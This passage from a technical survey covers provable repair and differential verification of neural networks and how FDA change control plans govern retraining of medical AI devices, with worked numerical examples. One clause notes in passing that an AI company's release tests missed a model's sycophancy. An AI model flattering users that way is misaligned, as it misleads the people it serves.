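In *Provable Editing of Deep Neural Networks using Parametric Linear Relaxation*, Tao and Thakur avoid listing corners by calculating bounds on the output that depend on the new weights. Suppose an input x lies between 2.5 and 3.5 and its weight w is not yet fixed. The product wx is then at most the larger of 2.5w and 3.5w and at least the smaller, and linear inequalities can express both limits. Their method, PREPARED, carries such bounds through the network layer by layer and requires the final ones to lie inside Q. Some of the bounds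 are wider than necessary, so PREPARED can also miss a repair that exists.

PREPARED solved all 423 single-property problems taken from an annual competition for software that verifies neural networks, each in at most 45 seconds. It also solved 62 of the 66 problems that required a network to satisfy all its properties at once, while two other methods solved 45 and 48. To handle larger image classifiers and the language model BERT, PREPARED changes only the last few layers, which keeps the linear program small.

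Later work extends repair to other kinds of network and requirement. Nawas, Tao and Thakur, in *Provable Repair of Vision Transformers*, repair networks that use attention so that they are guaranteed to label a set of images correctly. Tao and Thakur (2025), in *Provable Gradient Editing of Deep Neural Networks*, constrain a network's gradients, which describe how its output responds to small changes in the input or inside the network. They tested this on image classifiers and on Llama 3 and Qwen 3 language models. A guarantee about gradients could control which words influence an answer, but it doesn't guarantee that answers to other prompts stay the same.

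Sun, Chen and colleagues (2026) write in *Shapley-Guided Neural Repair Approach via Derivative-Free Optimization* that methods with formal guarantees often struggle with larger and more complex networks. Their method identifies suspicious units and searches for better weights by trial and error. It typically lowers accuracy by less than 2%, but it provides no proof about the repaired network.

### Regions of pixels and requirements in words

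The main objection to provable repair is that people state requirements in words, while the proofs need numerically defined regions. "Detect pedestrians at night" doesn't correspond to any known set of inequalities over pixel values. A proof about a region that only approximates the requirement could give false confidence.

The objection hardly applies to some systems, because their inputs are physical quantities. One of Fu and Li's requirements for the collision-avoidance network is that it advise "strong right" if an intruder is near and approaching from the left. They express this condition as two position coordinates between 10 and 5,000 and an angle between −π and −π/2. A pilot or safety engineer can check whether those ranges match the description.

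For images, researchers build regions from examples. Sotoudeh and Thakur took a clear digit I and a foggy version I′ of the same image, and required the right label everywhere on the line between them:

(1 − t) · I + t · I′, for every t from 0 to 1

Each value of t corresponds to a different amount of fog. After a repair with 100 such lines, accuracy on other foggy digits rose from 19.5% to 62.4%. The network still got more than a third of them wrong, even though the proof was correct for every point on the 100 lines.

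Rotation is harder to describe this way. Tao and colleagues rotated five foggy images of the digit 8 to seven angles between −30° and 30°, and APRNN guaranteed the right label for every blend of the seven versions of each image. But a blend of two rotated digits looks like a double exposure, which generally differs from the same digit at an angle in between. When Tao and colleagues tested the five images at every whole degree in the range, accuracy was about 99.3%, and the few errors show that the proven region did not contain every rotation.

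A developer can also define the region by the network's internal features instead of the pixels of the input image. Fu and Li did this with a version of AlexNet, an image classifier with about 60 million weights, by starting the patch at a late layer. They expect the correction to carry over to images with similar features, and the patch needs far fewer parameters. But the developer no longer has a bound on which input images the patch can affect.

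For the pedestrian detector, a developer could use provable repair to guarantee detection of particular people the old network missed. Repairing the network along the line between a photograph and a uniformly darkened copy would cover every level of darkening in between, but not headlights, reflections or camera noise. The developer would still need tests with night images to support the claim that the detector works at night.

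The objection is weaker when the region describes where the network may have changed. An engineer can use the inequalities that define S without understanding them, because a program can check whether a stored image satisfies them. If the image doesn't satisfy them, its old result still holds, whatever the image shows.

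## Proving how far a retrained network departs from the old one

Fine-tuning a network or pruning it (removing weights to make it smaller) slightly changes nearly every remaining weight. Such changes are more common than repairs made with a linear program, where the engineer knows exactly how the weights changed. An engineer who has test results, and perhaps proofs, for the old network needs to know how much of that evidence still holds. Differential verification helps by proving a bound on the difference between the two networks' outputs over a stated set of inputs. If the team had proved a safety property of the old network, it may also be able to reuse parts of that proof.

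### Bounding the difference directly

Bounding each network's output separately and subtracting the bounds works badly, because it ignores the fact that both networks receive the same x. This is a problem even for the two-unit network, f(x) = max(0, x) − 2·max(0, x − 1), after the weight −2 becomes −1.5. For x from 0 to 4, the first unit's output lies between 0 and 4 and the second's between 0 and 3. These ranges place the old network's output in [−6, 4] and the new one's in [−4.5, 4]. Subtracting old from new then gives a difference in [−8.5, 10], which is too wide to be useful.

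It is better to bound the difference directly. Both units give the same values as before, and only the weight on the second has changed, by 0.5. The outputs therefore differ by 0.5 times the second unit's value. That value is between 0 and 3, so the exact range of the difference is [0, 1.5].

Paulsen, Wang and Wang (2020), in *ReluDiff*, extended this idea to deeper networks. Their tool pairs each unit with its counterpart in the other network and carries a bound on their difference through the layers. Let n be a unit's old value and n′ its new one, and let w and w′ be the old and new weights on a connection leaving it. What the connection passes on changes by

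w′n′ − wn = w′(n′ − n) + (w′ − w)n

The first term passes on the difference from earlier layers, and the second adds the difference that this layer's weights create. The next unit adds up these changes and applies its ReLU. If its input changes by Δ, its output changes by between 0 and Δ. For example, moving the second unit's threshold from 1 to 1.5 lowers its input by 0.5 everywhere. Its output then falls by 0 to 0.5, and the weight −2 turns this into a rise of 0 to 1 in the network's output.

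These same limits, 1.5 and 1, determined whether the engineer could skip the old test at x = 4. A differential verifier computes such limits for networks too large to work through by hand.

The verifier can also divide the inputs into smaller ranges to get tighter bounds. For x from 0 to 1, the second unit gives 0, so the weight edit's bound there is [0, 0], which proves that the edit changes no output in that range. ReluDiff divides the inputs whenever its bound is larger than ε, the largest difference the engineer will accept. It also tests sample inputs, and if the networks differ by more than ε on one, it returns that input as a counterexample, which the engineer can inspect as a possible regression.

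Paulsen and colleagues tested whether several tools could prove that a network gives the same output as an identical copy. ReluDiff proved it in less than a second. ReluVal, which was designed for single networks, was still running after several hours, and DeepPoly could not prove it. Of 842 properties of networks for aircraft collision avoidance, handwritten digits and human activity recognition, ReluDiff proved 745, and no other tool proved more than 413.

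When a unit may be either on or off within the range, ReluDiff replaces its formulas in x with fixed numbers, which loses precision. *NEURODIFF* (Paulsen and Wang, 2020) keeps more of the formula by bounding the change in such a unit with sloping planes instead of flat ones. It also gives some of these changes their own symbols, so that errors can partly cancel in later layers. The table shows the effect on the paper's example, a two-input network with weights rounded to whole numbers.

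| Method | Bound on the difference in output |
| --- | --- |
| Bound each network and subtract | −21.83 to 21.12 |
| ReluDiff | −3.11 to 2.56 |
| NeuroDiff, sloping planes only | −1.97 to 1.42 |
| NeuroDiff, with the extra symbols | −1.65 to 1.18 |

On their larger benchmarks, NeuroDiff was up to 1,000 times faster than ReluDiff.

### The same label wherever the old network was confident

Even when the change in its scores is bounded, a classifier can still give a different label, because a tiny change can reverse the order of two classes that are almost tied. Over any large region, the old and new networks usually disagree on some inputs, because pruning or retraining moves the borders between classes at least slightly. Researchers had therefore proved agreement only in small neighbourhoods of chosen test inputs, such as all images whose pixels differ slightly from those of a given photograph.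 A new photograph will almost never fall inside one of these neighbourhoods.

Teuber, Kern and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Differential Verification*, get around this by exempting the inputs on which the old network was unsure. The engineer chooses a confidence threshold δ of at least 0.5. Whenever the old network gives a class a confidence of δ or more, the new network must choose the same class. Confidence here is the softmax value, which turns the scores into positive numbers that add up to 1. If the top class has a confidence of at least δ, its score leads every other score by at least

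ln(δ / (1 − δ))

For δ = 0.9 this is ln 9, or about 2.2. If a proof shows that retraining never reduces one class's lead over another by 2.2 or more, then every input that the old network classified with at least 90% confidence keeps its label. The claim can hold over a very large region because it excludes near-ties, which would otherwise have made it false.

The top class's lead also makes differential reasoning useful here. When Teuber and colleagues tried to prove label agreement without requiring such a lead, tracking the differences through the layers only slowed their tool down. Without an initial lead, any possible drop in the top class's score could change the label.

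They tested confidence-based agreement on networks that sort particle jets for CERN's Large Hadron Collider. These networks have to answer extremely fast, so physicists want to prune them. The regions were boxes spanning several input dimensions, sized in standard deviations of the data instead of tiny distances from one example. The table compares their tool, VeryDiff, with whichever competitor proved the most in each comparison. α,β-CROWN is a leading verifier for single networks.

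| Networks | What the tools had to prove | VeryDiff | Competitor |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Aircraft collision avoidance | Outputs differ by less than ε | 150 | 121 (α,β-CROWN) |
| Handwritten digits | Outputs differ by less than ε | 352 | 175 (α,β-CROWN) |
| Aircraft collision avoidance | NeuroDiff's version of that property | 169 | 121 (NeuroDiff) |
| Handwritten digits | NeuroDiff's version of that property | 457 | 410 (NeuroDiff) |
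| Particle jets | Same label where the old network is confident | 77 | 18 (α,β-CROWN) |

On the particle-jet problems that both tools solved, VeryDiff was faster than α,β-CROWN by a median factor of about 325. On the digit networks, it found fewer counterexamples than α,β-CROWN (62 versus 110).

The number of proofs means little without the confidence thresholds at which they hold. α,β-CROWN gave guarantees for ten of the particle-jet networks, and VeryDiff proved agreement for each of the ten at an equal or lower threshold. But for three of them, both tools could prove agreement only at a confidence of 99.99999%, which may exclude most of the inputs of interest.

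With this kind of proof and a reasonable threshold, an engineer can decide which regression tests to rerun. The old network's confidence on each stored test is already known or easy to compute. If a test input lies in the proven region and that confidence was at least δ, the new network assigns the same label and the engineer can skip the test. In Sheng and Lu's language models, the old model's confidence was only a statistical signal, but here the proof rules out a changed label. The engineer still has to rerun the low-confidence tests, where regressions seem most likely.

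Where the old network was confident but wrong, though, the proof of agreement guarantees that the new one makes the same mistake. Teuber and colleagues accept this because they treat the old network as trustworthy.

### Keeping the old proof's intermediate steps

If the team has proved that the old network's output stays in a safe range, sometimes the engineer only needs to know whether the new network's output stays in that range too, even if the two outputs differ.

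Many such proofs go through the network one layer at a time. The verifier computes a set S₁ that contains every value the first layer can produce, then a set S₂ that contains everything the second layer can produce from S₁, and so on. If the last set lies inside the safe range, the property holds. Cheng and Yan (2020), in *Continuous Safety Verification of Neural Networks*, propose storing these sets and, after retraining, checking whether each new layer still maps the stored set before it into the stored set after it. If every check succeeds, the old conclusion holds for the new network. Each check involves only one layer, and all the checks can run at the same time.

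Suppose a hypothetical requirement says that the two-unit network's output must stay between −6 and 4. The stored set for the first layer is [0, 4] for one unit and [0, 3] for the other. If the weight changes from −2 to −1.5, this set gives outputs in [−4.5, 4], so the old proof carries over. If the weight changes to −2.1, the set gives outputs as low as −6.3 and the check fails, although the lowest output the network can actually produce is −2.3.

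A failed check is inconclusive. The engineer can compute a wider set for the layer that failed and see whether the stored set for a later layer contains the result. In the worst case, none does, and the engineer has to redo the whole proof.

The same sets are useful when the network is unchanged but must handle a wider range of inputs, as when a vehicle's operating conditions expand. Cheng and Yan give an example with two inputs, each between −1 and 1. The stored proof allows one unit any value up to 12. If both inputs can go up to 1.1, rough interval bounds give a maximum of 12.4 for that unit, which is above the limit of 12, but an exact calculation gives 6.2. The old proof therefore also covers the wider range.

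Another condition uses a Lipschitz constant, a number that limits how fast the output can change as the input changes. If the constant is 100 and every new input lies within 0.02 of an old one, the output can change by at most 2. An old output range of 1 to 8 can then widen to at most −1 to 10. If the requirement was that the output stay between −10 and 10, it still holds.

The approach was tested on a one-tenth-scale car that follows a lane by camera. Its network turns each image into a point to steer towards. The test used an original network and four fine-tuned versions, each trained from the one before, and the safety property held throughout. For three of the fine-tuned networks, the new proof took between about 4% and 9% of the original proof time. For the other it took about 38%, because the original proof had been quick. These figures count only the slowest of the parallel checks,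 so the total computing effort was higher.

The savings were larger when the network stayed the same and only had to handle more inputs. Those proofs took at most about 5% of the original time, and the paper's most striking figure, 0.16%, comes from one of them.

The proof also covered only part of the network. Cheng and Yan left out the convolutional layers, which process the image first, because existing verifiers could not handle them. They kept those layers' weights fixed during fine-tuning. The property therefore applies to ranges of internal values that they recorded while the car was driving. An engineer has to run a new image through the convolutional layers to check whether it produces values inside those ranges.

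### Starting from the old proof's list of cases

If the bounds on a network are too loose to prove a property, a verifier can pick a ReLU unit and treat its "on" and "off" cases separately. This makes the bounds tighter, and the verifier can split each case again if necessary. With 300 units there could be 2³⁰⁰ cases, so the verifier has to choose splits that let it prove or disprove the property before there are too many cases to check.

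*Incremental Verification of Neural Networks* (Ugare, Banerjee and colleagues, 2023) presents IVAN, a tool that reuses the old proof's choices about how to split the problem into cases. It keeps the old proof's tree of cases, removes the splits that helped little, and starts the new proof from what remains. It also gives priority to splits that worked well before. In the paper's small example, IVAN bounds the output three times, compared with nine for a proof from scratch.

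IVAN bounds each remaining case again with the new weights, so an outdated tree can slow it down but can't make it prove something false. If the old cases aren't enough, it keeps splitting. Unlike stored sets, it doesn't depend on slack in the old proof, and given enough time it ends with either a proof or a counterexample.

On average, IVAN was 2.4 times as fast as starting from scratch for networks that classify digits and small photographs, and 3.8 times as fast for the aircraft networks in ACAS Xu. In the best case, it was about 43 times as fast, taking 1.7 seconds instead of 75.5. But in these tests the new network was the old one with its weights rounded to 16 or 8 bits, which changes them only slightly.

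Ugare and colleagues also changed every weight at random to see when the advantage disappears. IVAN was between 1.3 and 2 times as fast as a fresh proof on all five networks with changes of 2%, but slower on four of them with changes of 10%. They argue that even the 2% change is larger overall than what fine-tuning usually causes. That may be true, but the experiments in the paper's main text don't include a fine-tuned network, so the speed-up after actual retraining is still a guess.

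They also point out that tools have long reused proofs between versions of ordinary programs, which is easier than for neural networks because program changes are usually local.

### When reuse wastes time

*Uncovering the Limits of Proof Sharing for Neural Networks* (Das, Ugare and colleagues, August 2026) examines when reusing proofs stops being worthwhile. It considers a single fixed network, not a retrained one, and a huge number of related questions about one image, such as whether the label stays the same under every possible change to three pixels. Answering them can take 75,000 separate proofs per image.

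The tools in the study store templates, which are sets of values at some layer for which they have already proved that the network gives the right label. When the values from a later question fall inside a template, the tool can stop there. Cheng and Yan reuse stored sets in a similar way after the network changes, whereas these tools reuse templates for new questions about the same network.

When few questions matched a template, reuse made verification 1% to 14% slower than using no templates. Das and colleagues attribute this largely to units that are on for some inputs within a question and off for others. If these units differ from question to question, a template that covers many questions has to allow for all of them and soon becomes too loose to prove the label. Networks trained to resist small disturbances mostly had fewer such problems.

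Their remedy is to try 200 sample questions first and use templates only where enough of them match. Where templates did not help, this cut the average slowdown from 10.1% to 1.6%. In the best case, verification ran 2.1 times as fast as without templates.

A retrained network could well cause a similar mismatch, since its internal values may no longer fit the sets that the team computed for the old one. The study didn't test this, but a short trial before relying on an old proof would risk only a little time in that case too.

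### Matching units, network size and a formal claim

Differential verification works only if the two networks have a similar structure. ReluDiff and NeuroDiff need the same layers and units in both, though a pruned unit can stay in place with its weights set to zero. VeryDiff needs the same number of layers. IVAN needs the same architecture, because its cases refer to particular units. None of these tools could compare two generations of a language model with different architectures.

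Two networks with the same architecture can still be hard to compare tightly if their units no longer correspond. Swapping the two units in the small network, along with their output weights, leaves the function unchanged, but a tool that pairs units by position would then compare max(0, x) with max(0, x − 1). Following the differences with plain intervals gives a bound of [−12, 12], which is looser than the [−10, 10] from bounding each network separately. A network retrained from new random weights will probably have this problem throughout, while the units of one fine-tuned in small steps should mostly still match the old ones.

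The networks in these studies are also small. ACAS Xu's networks have 300 ReLU units each, the largest network in IVAN's tests has 9,508, and the largest in the study by Das and colleagues has 8,448. Teuber and colleagues prove that deciding whether two ReLU networks always give the same label is coNP-complete, so every known method takes time that grows exponentially with network size in the worst cases. The comparisons show that better tools have solved many more problems, but a low-rank adapter on a language model with billions of weights is far beyond what they can handle, even though the adapter's developer knows the exact difference in weights.

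Proving a safety property, like provable repair, requires numerical definitions of the permitted inputs and the safe outputs. For differential verification, the engineer only has to define the input region and the permitted difference in outputs, because the old network replaces a description of correct behaviour. This suits pruning and rounding, which are meant to preserve behaviour, and most published tests involve changes of this kind.

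The tool is less suited to a changed requirement, because it treats intended changes as violations. For the pedestrian detector, the engineer would want to prove that the network still behaves the same by day while leaving it free to change at night, but neither daytime nor night images have a numerical definition. The confidence threshold would exempt night images on which the old network had low confidence, but not an image of a dark street where it was 99% confident that nobody was there. A retrained network that now detects the pedestrian in that image would fail the proof.

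## Authorising changes in advance for medical devices

The networks in medical imaging software are usually far too large for differential verification, so a maker who retrains one has to show by testing that it is still safe. In the United States, the maker can agree with the FDA beforehand on the changes and the tests, in a predetermined change control plan (PCCP).

Unless the FDA has authorised a plan for later changes, it evaluates a device at one point in time and expects the device to stay largely the same. A maker who wants to change it significantly usually has to apply again, as the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026) explains. In December 2022, Congress gave the FDA the power to authorise such a plan together with the device. A maker who follows the plan can then release the planned changes without another submission. Plans are optional,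 as FDA staff told manufacturers in a webinar on the *Final Guidance* (2025).

The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (December 2024) describes what a plan should contain and is the source of the details below. The FDA issued a new version in August 2025. It has the same three parts, according to *Regulatory and scientific frameworks for AI-driven biosensor technologies in antimicrobial resistance monitoring*, and also includes a decision flowchart and example scenarios, according to Brown and Szewczyk's *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (2025).

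### The three parts of a plan

The first part, the description of modifications, lists each planned change, the reason for it and the performance the changed device must reach. The maker also states how often updates will happen, whether software or people will carry them out, and whether every device will get the same update or some hospitals will get their own. The FDA prefers a short list of specific changes that the maker can test.

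Suitable changes include retraining on new data to improve accuracy, accepting images from another make of scanner, and improving performance for a group of patients on whom the maker had too little data. All must stay within the device's intended use. A plan therefore helps most when the requirement stays the same and the maker wants the device to meet it better. In one of the FDA's examples, a maker that wants to use its device on patients outside the intended population needs a new submission.

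The second part, the modification protocol, describes how the maker will develop, test and release each change. It has four components.

| Component | What the maker sets out in advance |
| --- | --- |
| Data management | Where new data will come from, how experts will label them, and how test data will stay hidden from the developers |
| Retraining | What triggers retraining, which parts of the model may change, and how the maker will keep other functions unaffected |
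| Performance evaluation | The metrics, sample size, statistical tests and results required for release |
| Update procedure | How devices will receive the update, what users will learn about it, and how the maker will monitor it |

The performance evaluation also has to cover specifications that the maker doesn't intend to change but that the modification may affect. Retraining could affect any of them, so the safe reading is that the maker should test them all.

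The third part, the impact assessment, covers the benefits and risks of each change and how the planned tests address those risks. For each change, the maker compares a device with only that change to the unmodified device. The maker then discusses how the changes affect one another and their combined effect. Five optional changes allow 31 modified versions. Comparing each change alone and all five together covers six of these, and the maker has to reason about the other 25.

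The maker writes this assessment before retraining, so they can identify what might go wrong and choose tests for it, but they can't analyse how the new network differs from the old one because the new weights don't exist yet.

### Tracing each change to its tests

The FDA wants every planned change linked to the methods that support it, and suggests doing this in a table. In its sample table, changes 1 and 2 use the same data method (A), but each has its own retraining method (D and E) and its own performance evaluation (G and H). Change 3 uses methods B, F and I. All three changes use the same update procedure (J).

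A reviewer can use the table to check that every change has a test. If the maker later finds a fault in data method A, the table shows that changes 1 and 2 are affected. Like the pedestrian detector's trace links, the table's links connect documents rather than the network's weights.

The FDA also asks the maker to compare each new version with both the original device and the last modified version. Each comparison can catch a loss that the other misses. Suppose a device detects 92% of cases and an update may lower this by at most 2 percentage points. Three updates that each lose 1.5 points would all pass a comparison with the previous version but together lower detection to 87.5%. A comparison with the original would stop the second update. Suppose instead that one update raises detection to 97% and the next returns it to 92%. The second update would pass a comparison with the original,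 although hospitals would lose 5 points compared with the device they are using.

### Deciding whether a change falls outside the plan

Before releasing a change, the maker has to check that the description of modifications includes it, and that the maker followed the protocol's methods and met its performance requirements. If both are true, the maker records the change in its quality system and releases it.

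A change that isn't in the plan falls under the ordinary rules, which require a new submission if the change could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. If the change is in the plan but the maker departed from the protocol, the maker will probably need a new submission. In one of the FDA's scenarios, a maker retrains software that recommends ventilator settings, as planned, but has to use a different reference standard (the method for establishing the right answer) from the one in the protocol. The maker needs a new submission even if the retrained software is better than the old.

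If a change fails its tests, the maker records the failure and doesn't release the change. The maker may repeat the tests only after tracing the failure to a cause unrelated to the plan. A maker who releases a significant change in breach of the plan may face legal action, including seizure of the device.

### Retraining a patient monitor

One scenario in Appendix B of the guidance concerns intensive care software that analyses signals such as heart rhythm and blood pressure, and sounds an alarm when a patient's condition becomes unstable. The maker plans to retrain it on more data to reduce false alarms. Under the plan, the reduction must be statistically significant, and sensitivity (the share of unstable episodes that the software detects) must not fall more than a set margin below the original device's.

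The FDA leaves the numbers open, so the following ones are invented. Suppose the original sensitivity is 90% and the margin is 3 points. The maker then has to show that the new sensitivity is above 87%. The retrained model detects 895 of 1,000 episodes in the test data, or 89.5%. If the 90% baseline is treated as exact, the lower end of the 95% confidence interval is

0.895 − 1.96 · √(0.895 · 0.105 / 1,000) ≈ 0.876

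The lower end of the interval is above 87%, so the model passes. If the maker had tested the model on only 200 episodes and it had detected 179, the sensitivity would still be 89.5%, but the lower end would be about 85.3% and the model would fail. The maker therefore needs to set the sample size in the plan.

If false alarms have also fallen enough, the maker can update the labelling, inform users and release the new version without a submission. But the test limits only the overall rate of missed episodes, so negative flips can go undetected. A concentration of them in one group of patients would show up only if the maker had chosen to include a separate test of that group in the plan.

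In the FDA's second version of the scenario, retraining leaves sensitivity and the false alarm rate unchanged, but the maker notices that the model can now predict instability before it begins and wants to advertise this ability. The plan doesn't mention the ability and contains no method for testing predictions, so the maker needs a new submission. A maker who ran only the planned tests might not have discovered the ability, just as OpenAI's release tests did not measure sycophancy.

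### How many makers use plans

In *Use and Public Reporting of Predetermined Change Control Plans*, a research letter in *JAMA Health Forum*, Dabek, Bourgeois and colleagues (2026) studied these plans and what the public can learn about them. They found that of 794 AI devices the FDA authorised from 2023 to 2025, 43 (5.4%) had a plan, as Eglovitch (2026) reports in *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices*.

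| Element reported | Share of the 43 plans |
| --- | --- |
| List of modifications | 90% |
| Modification protocol | 83% |
| Plan for notifying users | 74% |
| Impact assessment | 72% |
| All four | 72% |

Outsiders can't find any mention of an impact assessment for about 12 of the 43 devices. The FDA recommends that public summaries describe the planned changes, the tests and the required performance, but makers may withhold trade secrets. The percentages also measure only how often each element appears, not whether it contains enough detail for a hospital to judge an update.

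Dabek and colleagues say that the low uptake may be a missed opportunity and that the barriers have not been identified. One explanation could be that makers seldom retrain their devices. Wu, Wu and colleagues (2024) found in *Regulating AI Adaptation* that fewer than 2% of AI devices had a reported update through retraining on new data, while nearly a quarter had reported new functions and marketing claims. New functions are harder to include in a plan. In another of the FDA's scenarios, a maker retrains software that checks feeding tubes on chest X-rays so that it also detects pneumothorax (air trapped between the lung and the chest wall). The software performs equally well on both tasks, but the maker still needs a new submission.

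At least one maker has used a plan to update its device. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* describes an update to Fibresolve, software that helps diagnose a form of lung scarring. The new version had to meet the original's targets for sensitivity and specificity (the share of patients without the disease whom it correctly clears). The maker put each patient's data in only one of the training, tuning and test sets, and checked that the new version was not inferior to the previous one in subgroups of patients.

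### A pneumothorax detector that improved at one hospital and got worse at another

Wu and colleagues also tested how retraining affects pneumothorax detectors. They measured performance by AUC (area under the curve), which Sheng and Lu call AUROC. Here, AUC is the probability that a detector gives a random X-ray with a pneumothorax a higher score than a random one without.

Suppose a model gives scores of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4 to three X-rays that show a pneumothorax, and 0.7, 0.3 and 0.2 to three that don't. Nine pairs contain one X-ray of each kind. The X-ray with the pneumothorax has the higher score in seven of them, so the AUC is 7/9, or about 0.78.

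When the researchers ran the detectors on X-rays from new hospitals, the AUC fell by as much as 0.18. For a detector that started at 0.95, a drop of that size would raise the share of pairs of positive and negative X-rays ranked in the wrong order from 5% to 23%. Retraining on data from the new site recovered up to 0.23, but the two maxima may come from different hospitals, so they don't show that retraining more than made up for the loss. After this retraining, performance at the original hospital fell significantly.

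Wu and colleagues present this as a single example, so it doesn't show how often the problem occurs. But a maker could easily write a plan for this kind of update, since it uses the same type of image for the same purpose.

Whether the plan's tests would have caught the drop depends on which X-rays they included and how the maker combined the results. The next table shows an invented case in which each hospital contributes 500 X-rays with a pneumothorax.

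| Test images | Sensitivity before retraining | Sensitivity after retraining |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original hospital | 92% | 84% |
| New hospital | 74% | 90% |
| Both together | 83% | 87% |

This update would pass under a plan that required only better overall sensitivity. Comparing the new version with the original device, as the FDA asks, wouldn't reveal the drop if the maker compared only the bottom row. A separate limit for each hospital would catch it, for example that sensitivity may not fall by more than 3 points at any hospital. The FDA asks makers which subgroups they need to evaluate, and gives differences in how hospitals acquire images as an example, but it lets makers choose the subgroups in their plans.

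The test set may not even include the original hospital. The FDA recommends that test data generally come from different sites than the training data, because a detector may do unusually well at a hospital whose images it has learned from. This helps the maker estimate performance at an unfamiliar hospital, but if the original hospital supplied the first training images, following the advice strictly could exclude it from the test set and hide the regression there. To detect the regression, the maker would have to set aside images from some of that hospital's patients before the first training run and keep them for every later comparison.

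AUC shouldn't be the only measure either, because it depends only on the order of the scores. If retraining halved all six scores in the small example, the AUC would still be 0.78, but with an alarm threshold of 0.5 the detector would find none of the three pneumothoraces instead of two. A plan should therefore also limit changes in sensitivity and specificity at the threshold hospitals use.

In an appendix, the FDA asks another useful question: will the maker rerun earlier patients' data on the updated model and report clinically meaningful differences? Doing so would reveal which individual inputs from the original hospital now produced different outputs, even before anyone had established which outputs were right. The FDA also asks about monitoring after release and plans to return to an earlier version. Monitoring could detect the drop too, but only after the detector had missed patients.

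The maker could also avoid the drop by giving the retrained model only to the new hospital. The FDA allows plans with local updates, and its ventilator example includes one that the maker installs only at the sites concerned. The original hospital keeps its old weights, so retraining can't change its results. This limits the impact to the new hospital without any analysis of the network. However, the maker has to test, label and monitor two models, and choose between them when a third hospital buys the device.

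### Planned changes under the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act has a similar exception. Providers of high-risk AI systems, which include many medical devices, must show in a conformity assessment that their systems meet the Act's requirements. They need a new assessment after a substantial modification, which is broadly a change that the provider didn't plan for in the first assessment and that affects compliance or alters the system's intended purpose. According to *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act*, providers can avoid a new assessment for changes that they defined in advance and recorded in the technical documentation.

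The Act doesn't specify how detailed that record must be, whereas the FDA gives makers a structure, sample questions and worked scenarios. EU medical device law handles changes mainly through the maker's quality system and notified bodies, the organisations that assess devices before they go on sale, and has no direct equivalent of the Act's "substantial modification". A maker could therefore have to judge the same retraining under two different tests.

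The Act's duties for high-risk systems don't apply yet. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, July 2026) reports that an amending law moved them to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The later date applies to AI in products that other EU laws already regulate, including medical devices.
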